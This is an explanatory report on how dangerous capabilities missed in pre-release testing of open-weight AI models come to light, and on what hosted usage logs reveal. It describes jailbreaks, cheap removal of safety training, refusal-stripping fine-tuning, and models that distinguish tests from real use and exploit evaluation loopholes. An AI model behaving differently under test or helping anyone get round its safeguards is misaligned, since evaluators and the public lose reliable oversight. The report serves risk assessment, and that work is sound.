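# How Missed Dangerous Capabilities in Open-Weight AI Models Are Discovered After Release

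## What a developer can see before and after the weights are public

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Some developers keep the weights on servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Before either kind of release, many developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as writing software that breaks into computers or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. These tests can miss a capability, and who can find it after release depends partly on who holds records of how people use the model.

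### One request in two releases

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can write working exploits (programs that break into a system through a flaw) for common office routers. The model fails all forty test tasks, and the developer wrongly concludes that it lacks the capability. The same model succeeds on about one task in five when given a debugging tool and a few hundred attempts per task, but nobody at the company tried that setup.

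Suppose the developer offers this as a hosted model, which users can reach only through servers run by the developer or a contracted provider. A criminal opens an account, connects a debugging tool, asks for a router exploit and gets one. The request and response pass through those servers, so the developer can keep the whole exchange in its usage logs, along with the account details and times. Quite possibly, no one will ever read these logs. But an automated filter may flag the exchange, or an analyst may notice that four new accounts are all uploading router software. The developer then has a concrete example of the capability that its testers judged absent.

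Now suppose the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight. The same criminal downloads the file, copies it to a private machine and types the same request. Any record of the request stays on that machine, and the developer knows at most that its download count rose by one. In CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described such models as helpers that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

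Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers for paying customers, and the criminal might use one of these services. The company running it can log the request as the original developer would have, but the developer still can't see it.

### How testers come to miss a capability

The forty router tasks are a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specified task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Problems usually come from these conditions, which testers set by choosing the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and any further training they give the model. Bringing out what a model can do is called elicitation. When elicitation is weak, the evaluation yields a false negative, meaning the model fails the test although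 it has the capability.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data, so a developer has to consider what others could easily make the model do as well as what it can do as released. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on a few examples, or letting a model reason in repeated steps, raised performance well above the advertised level. They also read the technical reports of ten heavily downloaded language-model families from 2025. OpenAI was the only developer that had documented fine-tuning its model, gpt-oss, for harmful tasks as a test before release. They note that other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

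Unlike an evaluation, a safeguard stops a model from using a capability it has, for example through trained refusals or an output filter. The developer controls the safeguards on a hosted model, but the user controls them on a private copy. The US standards agency NIST (2026) judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. *Public Safety*, a 2024 review of open weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cited an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer of an open-weight model therefore cannot rely on refusals to block a capability that its testers missed.

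Nobody has counted how often testers miss dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that such capabilities "could go undetected before deployment" because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This warning applies to both hosted and open-weight models, but the two differ in what happens after release.

### What the developer loses and what it keeps

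| Information | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and responses | Developer or its contracted provider can log them | Only whoever runs the copy can log them |
| Accounts | Developer can link requests to an account | An outside host may have accounts; a private copy has none |
| Patterns across users | Developer can compare all accounts | Each host sees its own customers; no one sees private copies |
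| Logs of the developer's own service | Cover all ordinary use | Cover only the customers who choose that service |
| Download counts | None | Available from distribution platforms |
| Derivative models (modified copies) | Few, and on the developer's servers | Visible if someone uploads them publicly |
| Messages from users and researchers | Yes | Yes |

The row on patterns may be the most important for finding a missed capability. A single request about router software could come from a student or a repair technician. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when four accounts work through the same firmware in the same week and succeed more and more often, and only someone who can compare accounts will notice that pattern.

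Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. They put "loss of visibility for developers" first among the misuse risks of open weights. They write that once the weights are out, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source, which makes harmful uses harder to prevent and remedy. They add that developers cannot know when somebody has removed the safeguards and fine-tuned the model for a malicious purpose. After release, they write, "there is no centralized point through which the developer can observe" use, and they call the available monitoring methods underdeveloped.

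This statement carries some weight because Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release and the same document argues at length for its benefits. But it describes how the technology works and includes no measurements. Tse and colleagues do not estimate how much abuse a developer would have found with the logs, and they discuss misuse in general, which includes more than the discovery of missed capabilities.

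A developer that offers a model through its own interface can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its usage policy. Casper and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and at Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, write that open-weight models "cannot be centrally monitored or moderated", though they soften this to "generally cannot" in the next lines. They add that because use is so scattered, outside researchers also struggle to learn how far a model has spread and what effects it has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to monitor or moderate use as one of five properties that distinguish open-weight models, a list that goes back to Kapoor and colleagues in 2024.

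*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable systems, lists what a model's host can do that a publisher of weights cannot do for a downloaded copy. The host can observe how the model is used by monitoring use, detecting anomalies and investigating abuse. It can also intervene by limiting request rates, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. A developer that publishes weights gives up both abilities for downloaded copies, but only losing the ability to observe use directly affects how soon anyone discovers a missed capability.

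After the weights are public, a developer can see only part of how its model is used. Many developers of open-weight models also sell hosted access to them, and their logs cover those customers as well as any other company's would, but people with something to hide have an obvious reason to avoid the hosted service. The logs are more useful if the hosted service comes first, because the developer can then watch real use while it can still withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, wider hosted access followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This was probably the model covered in Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026), which appeared in late August, when Z.AI was days from publishing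 weights that it said rivalled leading Western systems in cybersecurity. Staged release of this kind seems to be recent, as Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in any of the technical reports they read from 2025.

Download counts measure interest but provide little evidence of use. Public derivative models are more informative. A copy modified to break into computer systems is evidence of what somebody wanted and perhaps of what the model can do. But NTIA observed that modifications are difficult to monitor unless their makers upload the results, and the most worrying users are the least likely to do so.

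Reports from outsiders are the only source of information that a developer fully keeps after publishing a model's weights, and they help only if someone at the developer reads them. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CBS News that it had jailbroken Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but said it had received no reply.

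Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring for open-weight models to shift to distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy the models. A hosting company can already see its customers' requests, and a platform can see who uploads and downloads models. But they may not keep these records, check them for signs of an unexpected capability, or tell the developer what they find. A hosting company also has less reason than the developer to know which capabilities the developer had judged absent.

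### From lost visibility to late correction

Some people who worry about open weights draw a further conclusion from this about time and learning. Their argument has four premises.

1. Tests before release miss some dangerous capabilities.
2. Usage logs would reveal some of the capabilities that testers missed.
3. The remaining routes to discovery, such as outside testing, incident reports and the study of public derivatives, are slower than logs or less complete.
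4. Correction and learning depend on discovery.

If all four hold, publishing the weights delays correction and reduces what evaluators can learn from their mistakes. Discovery here means the moment when someone able to act on a missed capability has credible evidence of it. The criminal with the router exploit has evidence but does not intend to use it to fix the problem or warn anyone, so the criminal's success does not count as discovery. Correction means any action taken because of a discovery, from changing the next model to warning the people at risk.

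A developer that hosts its model can discover problems and correct them, as the argument supposes. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News attributes the finding in part to the company's oversight of a closed system. Anthropic said that it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The case shows that logs can reveal misuse, but it doesn't show that they can reveal capabilities the developer had tested for and judged absent.

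Logs also have limits, and premise 2 has to hold despite them. Tse and colleagues concede that even the providers of closed models have a narrow view of what happens downstream. OpenAI could withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it hosted the model, but according to Casper and colleagues, evaluation by outsiders, not hosting, had revealed the model's excessive flattery and its encouragement of self-harm.

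Defenders of open weights dispute premise 3. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter claiming that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". They reason that because anyone can examine, fine-tune and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, more people will look for flaws and some will look harder. Bengio and colleagues agree more cautiously that wider access makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will identify harmful flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop by calling the opposite "at least as likely". Neither side's statement is evidence about how quickly flaws are found. Outsiders can also test hosted models within the host's limits, so the fair comparison is between the extra discoveries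 that full access makes possible and the discoveries the developer would have made from its logs. If the gain from full access is larger than the loss of the logs, premise 3 fails and open weights lead to earlier discovery.

Premise 4 is the least disputed, but the two releases differ here for a reason unrelated to visibility. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Suppose a researcher had told the router model's developer about the exploits on the day of release. The developer could have restricted a hosted model that afternoon. With the weights public, it could have warned the router manufacturers and changed its next model, but every copy already downloaded would have kept writing exploits.

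## What counts as a missed capability

The argument about late correction starts from the premise that tests before release miss some dangerous capabilities. Whether they do depends on what counts as a miss. A missed capability is a dangerous one that the developer judged absent when the model already had it or someone could add it at low cost. Developers can make this mistake in three ways.

In an *elicitation miss*, the model has the capability at release and known methods would bring it out, but the testers do not use them. In a *later-method miss*, the testers find nothing with the best methods of their day, but someone later invents a method that takes few resources and works on the same weights. In a *judgement miss*, the testers measure the model's skill correctly, but the developer wrongly concludes that the skill is harmless. Suppose the developer of the router model judged before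 release that the model posed no danger to routers. The table classifies five discoveries that might follow.

| What comes to light | Classification |
|---|---|
| The model writes working exploits when given a debugging tool that existed at release | Elicitation miss |
| A training recipe published a year later lets it write exploits, for $50 | Later-method miss |
| Testers knew it could attack one old router, which the developer thought nobody used; millions of homes use it | Judgement miss |
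| The developer knew it could write exploits and trained it to refuse; someone removes the refusals | Failed safeguard |
| A company spends $5 million training it on a private collection of exploits | Added capability |

If the developer knew about the exploits and relied on refusals to contain them, it misjudged a safeguard, and there was no missed capability to discover. A miss also requires a firm judgement that the capability is absent. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it added protections as a precaution. If someone later proved that the model could do this, Anthropic would not have missed it. A developer that releases a model without testing for a capability is a harder case, but it has arguably judged the capability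 absent by acting as if it were.

The line between a missed capability and an added one is less clear. With enough data and computing power, people could train almost any large model to do almost anything, so the definition needs a cost limit, but there is no accepted figure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) proposes testing for the ways a malicious party "could feasibly modify the model", without specifying which party. Anyone can afford a $50 recipe, while states and companies can afford a $5 million training run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* criticises developers for leaving their assumptions about attackers implicit. When they do, people can agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about whether its developer missed a capability.

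Judgement misses depend on different assumptions. Meta's Frontier AI Framework sets risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe. A developer using such a threshold can measure a skill correctly and still release the model because it believes attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If that belief is wrong, the developer has made a judgement miss that better testing would not have prevented.

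### Why tests miss

Elicitation is too weak if it leaves a model's refusals in place. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't show whether it was able to. After further training that removed the refusals and improved its biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

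Testers can also set the wrong tasks. Most of Wallace and colleagues' biology tests used harmless tasks, such as finding the error in an ordinary laboratory procedure, as stand-ins for dangerous work. Their hacking tests used competition puzzles and small simulated networks, which they describe as simpler than real company systems. A model might do badly on the puzzles but well on a kind of real software that the tests left out. Even a well-chosen task can mislead testers if the model behaves differently when tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned.

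Even with good elicitation, the right tasks and a consistent model, testers may make too few attempts. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The rule of three, a short calculation, gives one reason.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises. When n is large, it reaches 5% at a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n failures and no successes, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 3/n.

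With 300 failures, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If people download the model and make a million attempts, a 1% success rate would produce 10,000 successes. The true rate could be lower, or even zero. But if it were one in 10,000, testers would see no success in 300 trials about 97% of the time, while a million attempts would produce about 100 successes. Testers would need three million trials without a success to lower the limit to one expected success in a million attempts.

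The calculation also assumes that later users work under the same conditions as the testers. The router model failed forty tasks, which implies a success rate of at most about 7.5%, but that limit applies only to single attempts without a debugging tool. With the tool and several hundred attempts, the model succeeds on one task in five. More trials under the original conditions would have lowered the limit and made the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. The independence assumption can also fail, because 300 attempts spread over ten tasks reveal much less about a new task than one attempt at each of 300 tasks.

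Rare successes matter most when the attacker can recognise them. An exploit clearly works or fails, so an attacker can have a program try each one and discard the failures. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles at least once. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public source code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, so one correct answer among a hundred wrong ones is far less useful.

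### What 1,000 examples did to an older model

The clearest demonstration that a released model can gain a large capability with little additional training comes from mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (January 2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in September 2024. They collected 59,029 questions and selected 1,000 difficult, varied and well-presented ones. They obtained a worked chain of reasoning and an answer for each from one of Google's Gemini models, then fine-tuned the Qwen model on the results. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, or about seven chip-hours.

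They also used a trick called budget forcing to make the model reason for longer. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop marker and inserts "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

| Test | Original Qwen model | After training | With budget forcing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
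| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

On the AIME, the model went from 8 correct answers to 17. The test has only 30 problems, but the model also improved on the other two tests.

Muennighoff and colleagues think the Qwen model already had this ability in September. They suggest that its original training included large amounts of reasoning and that training on their 1,000 examples "just activates" the ability. Two of their results support this. Training on all 59,000 examples took more than fifty times as long and brought no substantial further gain. A grader also marked only about 54% of the answers in the 1,000 examples as correct, so the model probably wasn't learning mainly from the answers.

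Other results fit less well with the claim that reasoning was already latent in the weights. A random 1,000 examples raised the AIME score to only 36.7%, so the content of the examples mattered. The examples also came from a stronger model, which may have passed on some of its skill. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, it still scored below the fine-tuned model. This doesn't prove that the ability was missing, since a correct answer can appear among the 64 without being the most common. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim that reasoning was latent, but it relies on the same experiment.

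The definition of a missed capability does not depend on this question, because it includes capabilities that someone can add at low cost, and seven chip-hours is a low cost. If competition mathematics were dangerous, the Qwen result would be a later-method miss. OpenAI had already shown that models could gain from longer reasoning, but it had not published its method, and according to Muennighoff and colleagues nobody had openly reproduced a clear version of the effect. A careful tester in September 2024 could have reported 8 correct answers out of 30 in good faith, and the report would have been out of date within five months.

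It is less clear that dangerous capabilities behave like mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and concluded that more reasoning does not yet help with tasks that are hard because they require knowing facts. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world. The Qwen result is therefore better evidence about skills that depend on reasoning, probably including some kinds of hacking, than about biological weapons.

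### Whether GLM-5.2 already had GLM-5.3's skills

A more recent and more difficult case involves hacking. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026). SemiAnalysis describes the licence as an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model. On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reported that the new model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.AI had substantially scaled up its post-training. Post-training turns a base model, trained mostly to predict text, into a useful assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

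Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "every gain comes from post-training", and the gains in hacking were large. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that require a working exploit, GLM-5.2 solved 29 with a two-hour limit and GLM-5.3 solved 105. The score on ExploitBench, another exploit test, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The score on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws rather than exploiting them, rose less, from 77.2 to 84.5. These are Z.AI's own figures, and it describes the ExploitGym setup for GLM-5.3 and two competitors but doesn't state that GLM-5.2 used the same one.

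Even if both models were built on the same base, people who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June did not yet have the August capability. They had the base with Z.AI's earlier post-training, but not the later post-training, and GLM-5.3's own weights were not yet public. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.AI planned to release them two weeks after the launch. By early September anyone could download them from Hugging Face.

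Longer testing of GLM-5.2, the June model, probably would not have revealed the extra capability seen in GLM-5.3. According to Z.AI's figures, raising the time limit from two hours to six let GLM-5.2 solve 39 ExploitGym tasks instead of 29, still far below the 105 that GLM-5.3 solved in two hours.

Z.AI has not said what the new post-training cost, so it is unclear whether someone could have added the August capability to GLM-5.2 at low cost. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI deliberately added data and training environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. That suggests substantial new training, so the capability looks more like an addition than a miss. If an outside team started from GLM-5.2's weights and reproduced the gain for a few thousand dollars, the capability would instead count as a later-method miss.

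Z.AI does seem to have misjudged how its training would turn out. It wrote that hacking skill "developed faster than we expected", and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.AI had aimed to make the model better at finding flaws and had not intended the model's exploit score to more than double. A developer that cannot predict how its own post-training will change a base model is poorly placed to predict the effects of further training by others.

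### A possible miss in Llama 3.1

Neither the Qwen nor the GLM model had a dangerous capability that its developer is known to have tested for and judged absent. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, comes closer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tested whether its models would help people plan a biological or chemical attack. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Llama 3 model with web search, a library of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Meta found no significant improvement from the model, consulted subject experts and judged the risk from release to be low.

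Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a much more worrying conclusion about the same model in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They held long dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B and two hosted models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a laboratory task relevant to producing dangerous viruses, and report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance. They concluded that these models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that developers' safety assessments underestimate the risk.

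Much of their case concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn in the laboratory and find hard to put into words. Many safety assessments treat it as a barrier that written advice cannot remove, but Brent and McKelvey argue that people can break this skill down into steps that a model can describe. They point to a Norwegian extremist who, without scientific training, taught himself enough chemistry from online sources to make explosives.

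They posted a first version of the study on 12 June 2025, almost eleven months after Meta released the weights, and RAND published the final version on 31 December, more than seventeen months after the release. If their finding is right, the discovery took no longer than those intervals, since they presumably had the evidence before publishing. They obtained it through conversation, which works equally well with a hosted model, and they report the same result for the two hosted models. The discovery would therefore have needed neither usage logs nor downloadable weights.

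The two findings are compatible, however. Meta measured whether people with the model wrote better plans than people with only the internet, while Brent and McKelvey judged whether the model's advice was accurate, without a comparison group. A model can give accurate advice and still add little to what a determined person could find online. Meta may have been right about the plans and wrong to infer that the risk was low, which would make this a judgement miss.

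It could also be an elicitation miss. The Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that Meta appeared to have tested only the version with its safety training intact, and found no sign that Meta had repeated the test with that training removed. If so, refusals might have held back the teams that used the model.

Critics of the RAND study doubt that accurate text leads to successful laboratory work. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic discussion, notes that the study's conclusions rest on Brent and McKelvey's own framework and exchanges with the models. It asks whether AI lowers the practical barrier or makes the written parts of the work "look deceptively easy". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that information is one part of a long chain leading to an attack, and that nobody had shown how better access to it raises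 the risk across the whole chain.

The best evidence on this point is a randomised trial discussed in *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post by one of the trial's organisers for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The trial divided 153 novices into a group with AI models and a group with only the internet, and both did laboratory work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The full set of virus-related tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. With groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people against five. These numbers are too small to rule out a real benefit, but they don't support the idea that accurate advice turns novices into competent virologists. The post also argues that novices are the wrong people to test, because past attackers such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were not novices. It treats people with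 some expertise who lack particular knowledge or equipment as a greater concern.

Benchmark scores also seem to count against Brent and McKelvey, but they may be weak evidence that a capability is absent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports seven scores for finding and fixing errors in biological procedures. Human experts scored between 38 and 85, while Llama 3.1 405B scored between 7 and 45 and was below the experts on all seven. But the smallest Llama 3.1 model, about one-fiftieth of the size, beat the 405B model on five of them. A much larger model from the same family should rarely do worse, so the benchmark may not have brought out what the 405B model could do.

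Llama 3.1 therefore remains a possible case of a missed capability. To confirm it, a study would have to show that people with some relevant training make more progress in the laboratory with the model than with the internet alone. Meta could have run a version of that study before release, though it would have taken months instead of six hours.

### How far worst-case testing reaches

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made the most thorough published attempt to avoid such a miss before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then measured the result. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Those resources go well beyond "low cost", so the study should have caught cheap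 modifications and many expensive ones.

The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning with a web browser and a mix of biology datasets, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 competition puzzles with access to a command line. They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

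In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The model still scored below o3 and, without hints, solved none of the simulated networks. Other methods of improving its performance, such as letting it choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, and OpenAI published the weights.

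This is good evidence against an elicitation miss at the High level. Although OpenAI ran the study on a model it wanted to release, it used its best training methods and published numbers that others can compare with their own. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, their hacking examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simpler than some already described in research papers. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They doubted that this would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained on roughly twice as much biological data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering worked much better in other studies, so this result may not apply to other models.

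The study provides much less protection against a later-method miss, since Wallace and colleagues could only try methods that existed in August 2025. They found that the model failed at hacking because it managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up too soon on approaches that were working. Better software around the model, or better training in long tasks, could reduce all of these failings without teaching it more about hacking, since they found few gaps in its knowledge of security.

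A year later, Z.AI's post-training more than doubled its model's exploit scores without changing the base model. GLM-5.3 is much larger than gpt-oss, and Z.AI may have spent far more on training than Wallace and colleagues did, so nobody can infer how gpt-oss would respond to the same post-training. Finding out would require repeating the 2025 study with current methods on the gpt-oss weights people already have.

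## What usage logs reveal and what they miss

OpenAI can rerun its tests on gpt-oss, but it cannot see how people have used their downloaded copies. The second premise of the argument about late correction is that records of this use would reveal some of the capabilities that testers missed. To discover one this way, someone at the company would have to find a revealing exchange among millions, work out who was behind it and recognise that the model had done something it failed to do in testing.

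### From a flagged request to a finding

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one case of this work in detail. In May 2026 a classifier, a program that scans requests for prohibited topics, blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that would affect how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. The virus is carried by mosquitoes and can cause weeks of severe pain.

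Anthropic's staff reviewed the blocked request. Such research can lead to vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. That worried the reviewers enough to open a fuller investigation, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the application.

The investigators then looked for related accounts and traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide its origin and used a zero-data-retention service, which does not keep the content of requests. But the people who built the platform had used Claude for their own work through other accounts that were not covered by that arrangement. In those accounts, which Anthropic could read, they described academic researchers as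 customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks.

The investigators also had to judge what Claude had contributed. At that point it had contributed nothing, because the classifier had stopped the requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, and Anthropic learned from the new activity that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal and that Claude was now helping to edit the results.

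After an investigation, a developer can change its safeguards and its tests. Anthropic doesn't list the changes that followed its five published biological cases, but it is more specific about conventional weapons. It recently launched classifiers for work on high-yield explosives and weapons development, and its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, built new evaluations of weapons engineering.

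Some investigations begin with evidence from outside the logs. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. In another case, nearly identical articles posted publicly within three minutes of each other revealed a network of about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic then used the logs to help connect this activity to particular accounts.

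### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's account covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means covertly copying Claude's abilities into another company's model. Five of the cases concern biology. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they do not show what ordinary misuse looks like.

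| Research | How it came to light | How long it ran | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | Classifier blocked a grant request | Not stated; operator returned within days of the ban | Nothing at first, later editing |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Not stated | Several weeks, thousands of messages | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Not stated | About an hour for one grant application | Drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis |
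| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Not stated | Not stated | Helped to build a catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Not stated | Not stated, but quarterly reports suggest months | Helped with the redesign and the progress reports |

Anthropic gives no start date for any of the five cases, so outsiders cannot calculate how long each went unnoticed. The orthopoxvirus case shows how little time there may be to intervene. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had a complete application after about an hour, so even an analyst who found it the next morning would have been too late to prevent the help.

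Anthropic could not determine whether some of this research was legitimate, even with access to the conversations. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. The orthopoxvirus applicants proposed to delete a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus in mice. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. Anthropic adds that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, as was the case for many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

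Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic, understandably, withholds the names of the institutions, the countries and the precise techniques. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that monitoring works, since it sells hosted models and argues in the same document for keeping user data and restricting advanced biology to vetted users. However, it admits that banned users came back and that its classifier did not block the venom and toxin work, which a company concerned only with advertising its monitoring might have left out.

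### Why bans do not count capabilities

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals.

These figures are almost useless for judging what Claude can do, because Anthropic can ban a user for breaking any of its policies, including the rule against using Claude from an unsupported country. That was the stated reason for banning the venom and toxin researchers in May 2026, although their case drew attention because of their work.

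One operator can also account for many bans. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to generate fake news. It also accuses Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Banning the reseller in the orthopoxvirus case, by contrast, would remove more than a dozen users at once. Bans could rise because there are more users, detection improves or more access is resold, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

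To count missed capabilities, a developer would have to count the tasks the model completed instead of the accounts that asked for them. If ten thousand accounts asked for the same router exploit and the model produced one that worked, that would count as one capability. If the model failed every time, there would be no capability to count, though the company might still ban all ten thousand accounts.

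### What an exchange can prove

Suppose the developer of the router model had kept it hosted and an analyst found the criminal's exchange with it. The request would prove that someone tried to get an exploit. If the model replied with code that the criminal went on to use, the exchange would also prove that the model helped, though perhaps only by writing code the criminal could have written anyway. To establish a missed capability, the analyst would need evidence that the exploit worked and that the developer had judged the model unable to write one. That judgment would be recorded in the test results, which the analyst may never have seen, and not in the usage logs.

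Anthropic presents none of its five biological cases as one in which Claude did something that tests had ruled out. The original chikungunya request was only an attempt, while the other four cases involved some help. The bird flu case comes closest to a direct comparison with earlier tests, and it supports them. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they gave limited help, consistent with its existing view that neither can perform expert-level biology.

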